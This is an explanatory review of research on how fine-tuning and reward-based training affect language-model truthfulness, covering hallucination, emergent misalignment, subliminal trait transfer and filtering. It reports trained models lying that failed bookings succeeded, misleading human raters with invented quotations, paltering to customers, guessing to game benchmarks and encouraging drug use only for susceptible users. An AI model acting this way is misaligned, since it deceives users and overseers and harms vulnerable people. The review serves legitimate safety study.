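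Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's model PaLM 2-S on questions such as "Where is Paris located?" with correct answers from the database Wikidata. They asked the base model each question with ten different prompts, and recorded its most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They called a fact "highly known" if the most likely answer was right every time, "maybe known" if it was right only some of the time, "weakly known" if it was never right but some of the random samples were, and "unknown" if no answer was ever right.

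They then trained separate copies of the model, each on facts from a single group, and tested them on new questions. One version of each copy stopped training when its accuracy on a separate set of questions was highest, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data. The other continued for 50 passes, until it had learned every training answer.

| Facts used for training | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, early stop | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
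|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After learning the unknown facts, the model got 44% of the highly known facts wrong. It had always answered these correctly before, and every training answer was true. Training on partly known facts worked best, perhaps because it gave the model practice in recalling facts it couldn't recall reliably.

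The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts slowly. When half of the training set was unknown, the model had learned most of the known half and little of the unknown half by the time its accuracy peaked. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to all their mixtures:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u.

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned, and u is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned. When half the training set is unknown facts, learning them all should therefore lower accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. It also fell, though by less, on question types missing from the training set.

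Removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference if training stopped early, but prevented most of the damage if training continued. Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping the questions about these facts and changing the answers to "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. As a share of all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, and right answers from 43% to 36%.

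### Why new facts cause errors

Gekhman and colleagues suspect that the training teaches a model to give answers that have no basis in what it knows. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested a more precise version of this idea in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. A model that has no link between a question and its answer can still reduce its training loss by learning which answers are common across the unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues call such an answer a blind guess, and predicted that the model would also answer unfamiliar questions this way after training.

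Researchers fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on multiple-choice questions. In one version of the training data, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the letters A to D, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. On the unfamiliar questions, guessing evenly among all four letters gives a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, while splitting the probability evenly between B and C gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached half B and half C.

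In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues used trivia questions with written answers. When they labelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often the less familiar a test question was. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on random questions, the model gave that answer about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. The labels therefore have to go on questions that are unfamiliar to the model being trained, and these differ from model to model.

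This explains what a model says about things it doesn't know, but it explains less well why a model would forget things it does know. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied that forgetting in newer models. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

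To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model about invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They also made two intermediate types by replacing one or two pieces of each name with random characters. The table gives the results for 10,000 places of each type. The similarity figures measure how close the base model's internal representations of the invented names are to those of real cities.

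| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Built from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million places, the fall was 39 points for the realistic names and at most 4 points for the random identifiers, although the model learned all the new facts in both cases. If a shortage of memory had caused the fall, it should have been similar in both cases.

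Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory that represents each name by a vector k and each answer by a vector u. One training step on a new fact, with name j and answer a, changes the score of answer y for an old name h by

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩.

Here η is the size of the training step, and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The angle brackets measure how closely two vectors match, so the last factor is the overlap between the two names' vectors. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises Greece's score for Milan, because Bergadena and Milan have similar vectors. The formula predicts which facts are most at risk but not how many the model will lose.

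Kaplan and colleagues take these results as evidence that the model doesn't merely learn a habit of guessing. But they tested questions the model could already answer, and a habit of guessing would do the most harm on questions it couldn't answer. Their explanation and Kang's may both be right, for different questions.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) taught models four details about invented people, such as birth year and university. They made some of the facts familiar by training the models on them beforehand. When all the facts about one detail were unfamiliar, accuracy on that detail fell by more than half for people the model already knew. Even a small number of unfamiliar facts greatly reduced accuracy if the training set contained no familiar facts of the same kind. The harm therefore depends on more than the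 overall share of new facts in the training set.

Both teams also found ways to limit the damage without removing the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model when its predictions moved away from those of a copy saved early in fine-tuning. The loss on known facts shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. Dang and colleagues found that including a few familiar facts near the end of training substantially reduced the errors.

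### Ordinary instruction data

These experiments used short questions about single facts, while developers usually fine-tune on longer answers that mix facts with explanation and advice. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Accuracy on a set of known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5% after fine-tuning. When they trained with the penalty, it rose to 85.2% instead. So ordinary instruction data lowered accuracy, but by far less than a training set in which half of the facts were new.

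Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, removed unfamiliar claims from real instruction data. They took 3,468 conversations that volunteers had written for a public project and split each answer into separate claims. For each factual claim, they asked the base model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, five differently worded questions and sampled two answers to each. The claim counted as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. 79% of the claims passed this test. Another model then rewrote the answers without the claims that failed, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little was left.

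Becker and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models by asking for biographies of 500 people and checking every claim against Wikipedia. Training on the original answers gave a model that refused 4 times, and Wikipedia supported 36% of its claims. After training on the rewritten answers, the model refused 252 times and 56% of its claims had support. That works out at about 2,000 unsupported claims instead of 9,000, but the number of supported claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561. (The paper also reports a score that rose from 34 to 76, but that score treats every refusal as fully accurate.)

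They then varied the share of known claims while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data the same. A second test, WildHalu, covers 500 people, places and other subjects that users ask about.

| Known claims in training | Refusals, biographies | Supported claims, biographies | Refusals, WildHalu | Supported claims, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 97 | 84.7% |
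| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 45 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 22 | 79.0% |

The share of supported claims hardly differs between 0% and 50%, although Becker and colleagues describe this as a steady trend. Nearly all the improvement comes from removing the last of the unfamiliar claims. Kang and colleagues' account may explain why. In the first version, almost all the training responses to unfamiliar material are refusals, while the other two versions also include confident answers. If this is right, a developer who removes most of the unfamiliar claims may get little benefit.

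The volunteers' answers probably contained some mistakes, and the base model would often have failed to recall a mistaken claim. The rewriting may therefore have removed false claims along with unfamiliar true ones. Another comparison in the paper is closer to a test of filtering out false claims. Becker and colleagues trained one model on answers that the base model had written itself, and a second on such answers with every claim unsupported by Wikipedia removed. In the biography test, the share of claims that were supported was 34.0% for the first model and 37.8% for the second. The main effect was to shorten the answers, since the second model made 59% fewer unsupported claims but also 52% fewer supported ones.

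### False answers and broader misconduct

Fine-tuning a model on false data can also change its answers on subjects the data doesn't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as recommending that AI rule over people. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment, and other teams have produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

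A developer is unlikely to train on such material by accident. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether answers that are merely false have the same effect, using questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They had a model write wrong answers and then rewrite each one three times to make it more wrong. Another model rated the results, and the team sorted them into five levels of wrongness. For example, the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid in an answer at the lowest level, in London at the third, and floating in the Gulf of Mexico at the highest.

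The team fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on each level in each subject, and on correct answers for comparison. They then asked the questions that Betley and colleagues had used, which are unrelated to the training subjects, and had a model judge the answers. Misaligned answers made up 4% of the total after training on the mildest mathematical errors and over 60% after training on the worst. Misalignment also rose in the other three subjects as the training answers became more wrong. The models did about as well as before on tests of general ability, so a general loss of ability does not explain the misalignment.

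Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the cause is a conflict between the answers the model is trained to give and what it believes. Before fine-tuning, they measured the probability the model gave to answers at each level when the alternative was the correct answer. The lower this probability, the more misaligned the model became after training on those answers, with a correlation above 0.8 in every subject. But an answer that places the Eiffel Tower in the sea is also more absurd than one that places it in Madrid, so the model may have learned to imitate someone who talks nonsense, and comparing the five levels can't distinguish between these explanations.

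It is also hard to determine what the models believe after training. When asked an open question, a model gave answers about as wrong as those in its training data, but in a multiple-choice test it still gave the true answer a higher probability. The result from a truthfulness probe on its internal activity fell between these two, with the trained falsehoods harder to distinguish from the truth than before training. By the multiple-choice measure, the open answers are lies, but the probe supports that conclusion less strongly.

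### One false fact in two framings

In a second set of experiments, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues changed only one fact at a time. They chose 12 facts that the model clearly believed, such as the result of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. For each fact, they produced three versions of the answers to 120 everyday questions. The first version was true. For the second, "instructed" version, they told the model that wrote the answers to answer incorrectly, based on a stated false claim, and never to admit doing so. For the third, "immersive" version, they described a world in which the claim was true and told the answer-writing model that it was certain of the claim. They then trained the new model on only the questions and answers, without these instructions.

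The team measured how much of the original belief survived training by comparing a probe's scores:

surviving belief = (average for true statements − average for false statements) / standard deviation for unrelated statements.

A positive value for surviving belief means the probe still rates the truth above the implanted claim. All the models trained on the instructed versions stated the false fact, but those with more surviving belief gave more misaligned answers. The correlation was 0.96 on Betley's questions, excluding one false claim about Pluto that did more harm than the formula would suggest, and 0.77 on a second set of questions.

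The immersive version of a fact led to less misalignment than the instructed version for all 12 facts on Betley's questions, and for 11 of them on the second set. It also usually left the model with less belief in the truth. This could explain part of the difference in misalignment but not all of it, because the immersive version led to less misalignment even when the remaining belief in the truth was the same.

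This is good evidence for removing false answers from fine-tuning data. Models trained instead on true answers to the same questions, written in the same style, gave no more misaligned answers than usual. The evidence comes from one fine-tuning method, LoRA, and two model families, Qwen and Gemma.

If misalignment comes from training a model to say what it doesn't believe, a true statement could also cause it when the world has changed and the model still believes the old fact. A filter that removes only false statements would leave these true ones in the training data. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues raise the possibility that developers could cause misalignment this way when they update their models, but all the claims that caused misalignment in their experiments were false.

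### Whether a filter would find such data

Developers already screen fine-tuning data for harmful content, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether such screening would catch their false facts. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged at most 2.2% of the answers in any false-fact set, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2% as harmful. On sets of bad medical and financial advice, the two flagged between 76% and 99% of answers. Llama Guard's flags partly reflect the subject, since it also flagged 49% of a set of prudent financial advice.

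A harm filter doesn't check whether a statement is true, so these results are only weak evidence about a filter that does. A fact-checker with an encyclopedia would easily find an answer that assumes Britain voted to remain. The most obviously wrong answers caused the most misalignment, so a checker that missed only the mildest errors would leave in the data that caused the least. The model could also help find the most damaging answers, because it gave them a low probability before fine-tuning.

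Chen and colleagues (2025) developed persona vectors, which can be used to screen training data. A persona vector is the difference between a model's internal activations when it shows a trait, such as dishonesty, and its activations when it doesn't. To screen a training set, a developer runs it through the base model and measures how far the activations lie in the vector's direction.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used persona vectors to score training data for eight traits. The two false versions of a fact, instructed and immersive, both scored higher than the true version on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the method detected the falsehood. But the two false versions had similar scores, although the instructed one did more harm. The researchers conclude that persona vectors can't predict how much a data set will misalign a model.

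The appendix supports a weaker conclusion. For all seven facts that the team screened this way, the instructed version scored higher on sycophancy, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. This difference may come from the instruction to assert the claim without qualification, in which case it wouldn't help screen data from another source. Across the 20 data sets from the first experiment, the machiavellianism score had a correlation of 0.78 with the misalignment that followed. The correlation for dishonesty was only 0.05, because its starting level differed from subject to subject. The vectors are therefore somewhat useful for predicting misalignment, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which trait to rely on.

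### Traits that pass through filtered data

Fine-tuning data can pass on a trait even when it contains nothing a filter would find. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format. A "student" model fine-tuned on these outputs named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even when the team also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

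The effect depends on the two models having the same starting point. It generally disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carry no hidden message that any reader could learn. Cloud and colleagues explain the condition with a theorem about small training steps, and a simple version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small change Δ. For any text, let J be the matrix that gives the effect of small parameter changes on the model's output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The part of this change that points towards the teacher is proportional to

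Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. So imitating the teacher on any text, even lists of numbers, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's or leaves the distance unchanged. If the student starts from different parameters, the outputs differ for many other reasons and the argument no longer applies.

This might also explain some of the results in *Knowingly Wrong*. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned the same model that generated their answers. It wrote the instructed version while following an order to answer incorrectly and hide it, and the immersive version while following a description of a different world. The fine-tuned model could have picked up some of this difference regardless of what the answers said. The team could test this by training a model from another family on the same answers.

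A developer can avoid most of this risk by not training a model on text from a misaligned model with the same origin. That requires a record of the text's source, because the content doesn't reveal the source.

### Repair by later correct data

In *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, Cho (2024) tested whether training a model on correct data can undo the damage from earlier training on false data. The experiment used about 20,000 questions about science, common sense, reasoning and programming. For most of them, ChatGPT supplied both a correct and a false explanation, which let Cho vary the share of false answers. The table shows the results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, including its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

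| False answers in training | Average of all tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.0% | 57.5% |
| 25% | 55.8% | 54.4% |
| 50% | 54.1% | 52.7% |
| 75% | 51.1% | 49.3% |
| 100% | 45.7% | 19.7% |

The model lost little accuracy until nearly all the answers in its fine-tuning data were false. When all of them were false, it scored below the 25% that random guessing would get on MMLU. It must still have been able to recognise many of the right answers, since it avoided them more often than chance would. Cho concludes that the model had learned to lie.

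Cho then retrained this last model on the correct answers. On most of the tests it recovered much of what it had lost, but it still did worse than a model trained only on correct answers. In the abstract of the published version, Cho describes the damage as "verging on irreversible", which the results in the earlier text don't support. Those results also come from a model trained entirely on false answers, and a model trained on data with only a few per cent of false answers should be easier to repair.

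According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that later training on harmless data, or mixing the bad examples with other data, can hide emergent misalignment from general tests. The misaligned answers returned when a prompt resembled the original training data. A developer who checks a repaired model only with general questions could therefore wrongly conclude that the correct data had worked.

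## Experiments on training that rewards approval, sales or test scores

In the fine-tuning experiments, someone supplied the answers that a model learned from, so a developer could at least inspect them. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model on its own answers, making those that score well more likely. A false statement can therefore become common even if no training text contains it, as long as the model occasionally produces it and the person or program scoring the answers rates it above the truth.

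A perfect truth filter would also leave many such statements in the training data. "Your flight is booked" is true in most of the texts where it appears, but false when an assistant writes it after the booking has failed.

### How a rare falsehood becomes common

Suppose the shop's sales assistant tells customers that the battery lasts ten hours 5% of the time, and six hours otherwise. Customers give one point for "ten hours" and none for "six hours". Developers usually combine such scores with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible result of this training gives each answer y a probability proportional to

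π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the answer's probability before training, R(y) is its score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.2, the odds of "ten hours" grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and its probability rises from 5% to 89%.

Even if cleaner pretraining text had reduced the false answer's starting probability to 0.5%, training would still have raised it to 43%. Real training can strengthen only the answers that the model samples, so cleaner text could stop some falsehoods from spreading by making them very rare. But "ten hours" is an ordinary thing to write about a laptop battery, and removing false text wouldn't make it rare.

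### Guessing on tests

*RL-ARC* (2026) explains that the standard reward for training a model to reason depends only on whether its answer is correct. Most benchmarks score models the same way. If an answer has a 40% chance of being correct, guessing earns 0.4 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

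Suppose two models know the answers to 80% of the questions on a test. One abstains on the rest and scores 80%. The other guesses, gets 40% of its guesses right and scores 88%, but gives false answers to 12% of the questions. A developer who chooses by score will pick the model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates answers from 1 to 10, and under the rating instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

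Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and an error would cost t/(1−t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right then expects to earn

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points, so the guess at 40% confidence earns 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some school examinations already use penalties of this kind.

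Stating the threshold matters because it determines whether a model should guess or abstain. A model told the threshold can guess on one question and abstain on another, whereas an unstated penalty forces its developer to choose a compromise. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalties in the main benchmarks, because if only a few specialised tests reward abstention, a model that abstains when it should will still score worse on the others.

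This argument identifies the best strategy, but training might not find it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) provides some experimental support, reporting that ordinary reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong scoring makes models less calibrated. Neither filtering the pretraining text nor letting the model search the web changes the incentive to guess, since a guess still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

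### Pleasing customers

Unlike tests, which at least reward a model for being right, customers may reward it for telling them what they want to hear. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with shopping assistants in *Machine Bullshit*. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's description of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth.

In Liang and colleagues' virtual shop, a customer sees the prices of three products and asks which has a particular feature. Only the assistant can see the products' specifications. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the specifications showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or didn't settle the question. They then compared models before and after training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion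 parameters, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the specifications said | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the specifications left the question open, the share of answers that treated the feature as unknown fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, changed similarly. False pretraining text can't explain the difference, because the specifications in the prompt were correct and the model had the same pretraining in both cases.

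One customer wanted a television with an OLED display. Before training, Llama 2 replied that the specifications for two of the three televisions didn't list the panel type and that the third was not OLED. After training, it replied that the first two could deliver "superior picture quality with deeper blacks", without mentioning that their panel type wasn't listed.

Liang and colleagues wanted to know whether the models had become confused about the products or less willing to report what they believed. They measured belief by asking a multiple-choice question and recording the probability that the model gave to the answer. They then compared belief with what the model told the customer, using a measure they call the Bullshit Index:

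index = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ) · √(q(1 − q)).

Here r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. The model's average belief is μ₁ for statements it presents as true and μ₀ for those it presents as false. The standard deviation of all the beliefs is σ, and q is the share of statements that the model presents as true.

Suppose an assistant gives half of 100 statements a 90% probability of being true and the other half 10%. If it affirms exactly the statements it believes, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it also affirms 80% of the statements it doesn't believe, r falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67, although its beliefs haven't changed.

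After the training on customer satisfaction, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The models claimed much more often that products had particular features, especially features to which they assigned a low probability. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training mainly made the models less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. This evidence suggests that many of the claims about missing features were lies. When the specifications didn't show whether a product had a feature, the model had a weaker belief to contradict, so a false claim was closer to a bluff.

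The index is a poor test for lying. A model that always says the opposite of what it believes has an r of −1 and an index of 0, the same index as an honest model, so telling the two apart requires checking the sign of r. A high index doesn't prove indifference either. The assistant in the example could have chosen to lie only when the truth would lose a sale.

Liang and colleagues also looked for "paltering", their term for misleading someone with true statements, like the sales assistant's remark that no buyer had complained. A filter that removes false sentences would not remove these statements. Paltering became more common after the training and also did more harm. On their scale, the estimated loss in the benefit customers got from their choices rose from 0.49 to 0.89 for paltering, but stayed about the same for unverified claims, at 0.58 before and 0.53 after.

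The models in these experiments were small, and another language model classified their answers. In two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, this judge's decisions about misleading language matched the participants' majority view 70% to 90% of the time. But the participants hardly agreed, so the majority was sometimes a weak standard. The effects were also smaller outside the shop. The four types of misleading language increased by about 8% to 10% in 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of adviser.

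### Persuading human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models trained for approval mislead real people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to imitate people's judgments, then train the language model to get high scores from it. If people tend to accept a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model may learn to give it high scores.

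Wen and colleagues used two tasks in which they could independently check whether an answer was correct. In one, a model with 7 billion parameters read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a reward model based on the general preferences of chatbot users.

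In the other task, a model wrote computer programs. In a pilot study, human raters tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward matched the raters' judgments almost as well as the raters' judgments matched one another.

The researchers then recruited 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. Raters had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgments. They didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after the training. The last two columns show how often they accepted wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

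| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly more time on the programs afterward, so they weren't making less effort. Most raters also made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs, so a few gullible people don't explain the result.

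The reading model invented evidence both before and after the training, but its inventions became more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The programming model learned to write programs too tangled for people to follow easily, so raters had to rely on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

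Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong outputs misled raters far less often. The problem therefore came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The outputs count as deception, but it is less clear that they were lies. The researchers tried a probe that had almost perfectly detected deliberately planted bad behaviour in another model, but it did little better than chance on their own models. Those models may have had no accurate belief, or the probe may have failed to detect one.

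The three-minute limit probably made the raters easier to mislead, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and few people can read that much in the time. But Wen and colleagues point out that the anonymous users who supply much of the real feedback often spend only about a minute on an evaluation.

### Filtering what the model learns from

A developer could try to remove false answers from reinforcement learning before the model learns from them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a filter of this kind in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that already had safety training. They repeatedly had the model talk to simulated users, collected the users' positive and negative ratings, and trained the model on them.

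In one setting, the assistant tries to book something for the user, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the error and tends to give a bad rating if the assistant mentions it. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on the conversation as if nothing had happened.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini review the conversations and discard those in which the assistant behaved harmfully. The model no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead. It might ask whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. Training still rewarded the model for avoiding an admission of failure. A stricter check for false statements wouldn't have caught the question about the weather, because it isn't false.

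Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour in the four settings Williams and colleagues studied, but no version of it worked best in all of them. In therapy-like and political conversations, the filter detected most of the harmful answers, although the model could still become harmful by learning from borderline answers that the filter let through. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, even as much as 75% of the total, had little effect on harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks.

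The harm could also be limited to a few users. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of simulated users gave good ratings to answers that encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them. Its scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change after the training, so a developer who measured average behaviour would have missed the problem.

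When the researchers let a model reason in writing before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They call this "motivated reasoning", comparing it to the way people find arguments for what they already want to do. The result is another reason not to treat a model's written reasoning as a simple record of its beliefs.

Models that learned harmful behaviour in one situation also showed it in others of the same type, and often in other settings. Evidence that cheating leads to more serious misconduct was weaker at the time. In a 2024 experiment described by Williams and colleagues, Denison and colleagues trained models on carefully designed sequences of tasks to see whether flattery would lead to tampering with the reward itself. Flattery led to tampering only in very rare cases.

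All the users in the study by Williams and colleagues were language models, and the researchers call one of their settings unrealistic. These limitations matter less given the result with 2% of users, because only a small minority of real people would need to reward bad answers. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. But these experiments can't show how often such behaviour would develop in a released chatbot.

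### Competing for sales, votes and attention

A model could also learn to mislead if its owner trains it to beat competitors. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini each picked the version they preferred from two versions of each text. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the winning versions. Like reinforcement learning in the narrow sense, this makes successful outputs more likely. In a second method, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

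GPT-4o checked the resulting texts against the original product description, biography or article. The table shows the share it flagged before and after training with the audience's comments.

| Type of text and problem | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Campaign statements, disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
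| Social media posts, disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one post about a bombing, the trained model put the death toll at 80, when the article said at least 78. In a sales pitch, it described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

The abstract gives relative increases, which look larger than the changes in percentage points. The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches in a test set of 1,024. The abstract pairs that rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

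Some of the changes may also be due to chance. When GPT-4o judged the same sales pitches three times, it flagged between 1.76% and 2.54% of the untrained Llama's pitches and between 2.54% and 2.73% of those from the trained model in the table. El and Zou repeated the whole experiment with a different simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography. Misrepresentation in sales rose again, but election disinformation didn't change on average. The untrained Qwen model's rate of social media disinformation was 2.70%, up from 1.66% in the first experiment. The new audience presumably didn't cause this difference, because the model hadn't yet trained on the audience's choices, so rates this low seem to vary considerably between sets of texts.

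The clearest effect was on Qwen's social media posts, where training with the audience's comments increased disinformation with both audiences. Llama's posts became more accurate, so competition doesn't push every model towards falsehood. The training made texts more persuasive to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou suggest that real audiences might limit the harm because they can use outside knowledge and punish invented facts.

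### Rewarding accuracy and calibration

Reward can also make models more truthful. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which training on human or AI preferences reduced hallucinations, including the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A rater who knows that broken mirrors don't bring bad luck will give the superstition a low score, and training will then make the model less likely to repeat it, even if it remains in the pretraining text. The experiment by Wen and colleagues with a reward for correctness also supports this conclusion.

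*Beyond Binary Rewards* describes a way to discourage bluffing as well. The model gives an answer along with its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1. Its reward is

R = y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is known as the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c².

The expected reward is largest when c equals p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The table compares this reward with the other ways of scoring a guess that has a 40% chance of being right.

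| Scoring | Guess, 100% confidence | Guess, 40% confidence | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Penalty of 3 for an error | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | −0.2 | 0.16 | 0 |

(The last row treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer given with zero confidence.)

*Beyond Binary Rewards* proves that the method works for any similar reward whose confidence penalty has an upper limit. The common logarithmic penalty has no such limit. It is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence. A model that honestly reported 40% confidence in a guess would earn about 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27 on average. It could do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which would earn 0.

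Leaving out the reward for correctness could cause a similar problem. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares two rewards for teaching a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to report its uncertainty about trivia answers. One uses only the Brier score, so the model can earn the maximum reward by giving a right answer with 100% confidence or a wrong answer with 0% confidence. If the training can change the model's answers as well as its stated uncertainty, this reward doesn't favor right answers over wrong ones that the model reports as certainly wrong.

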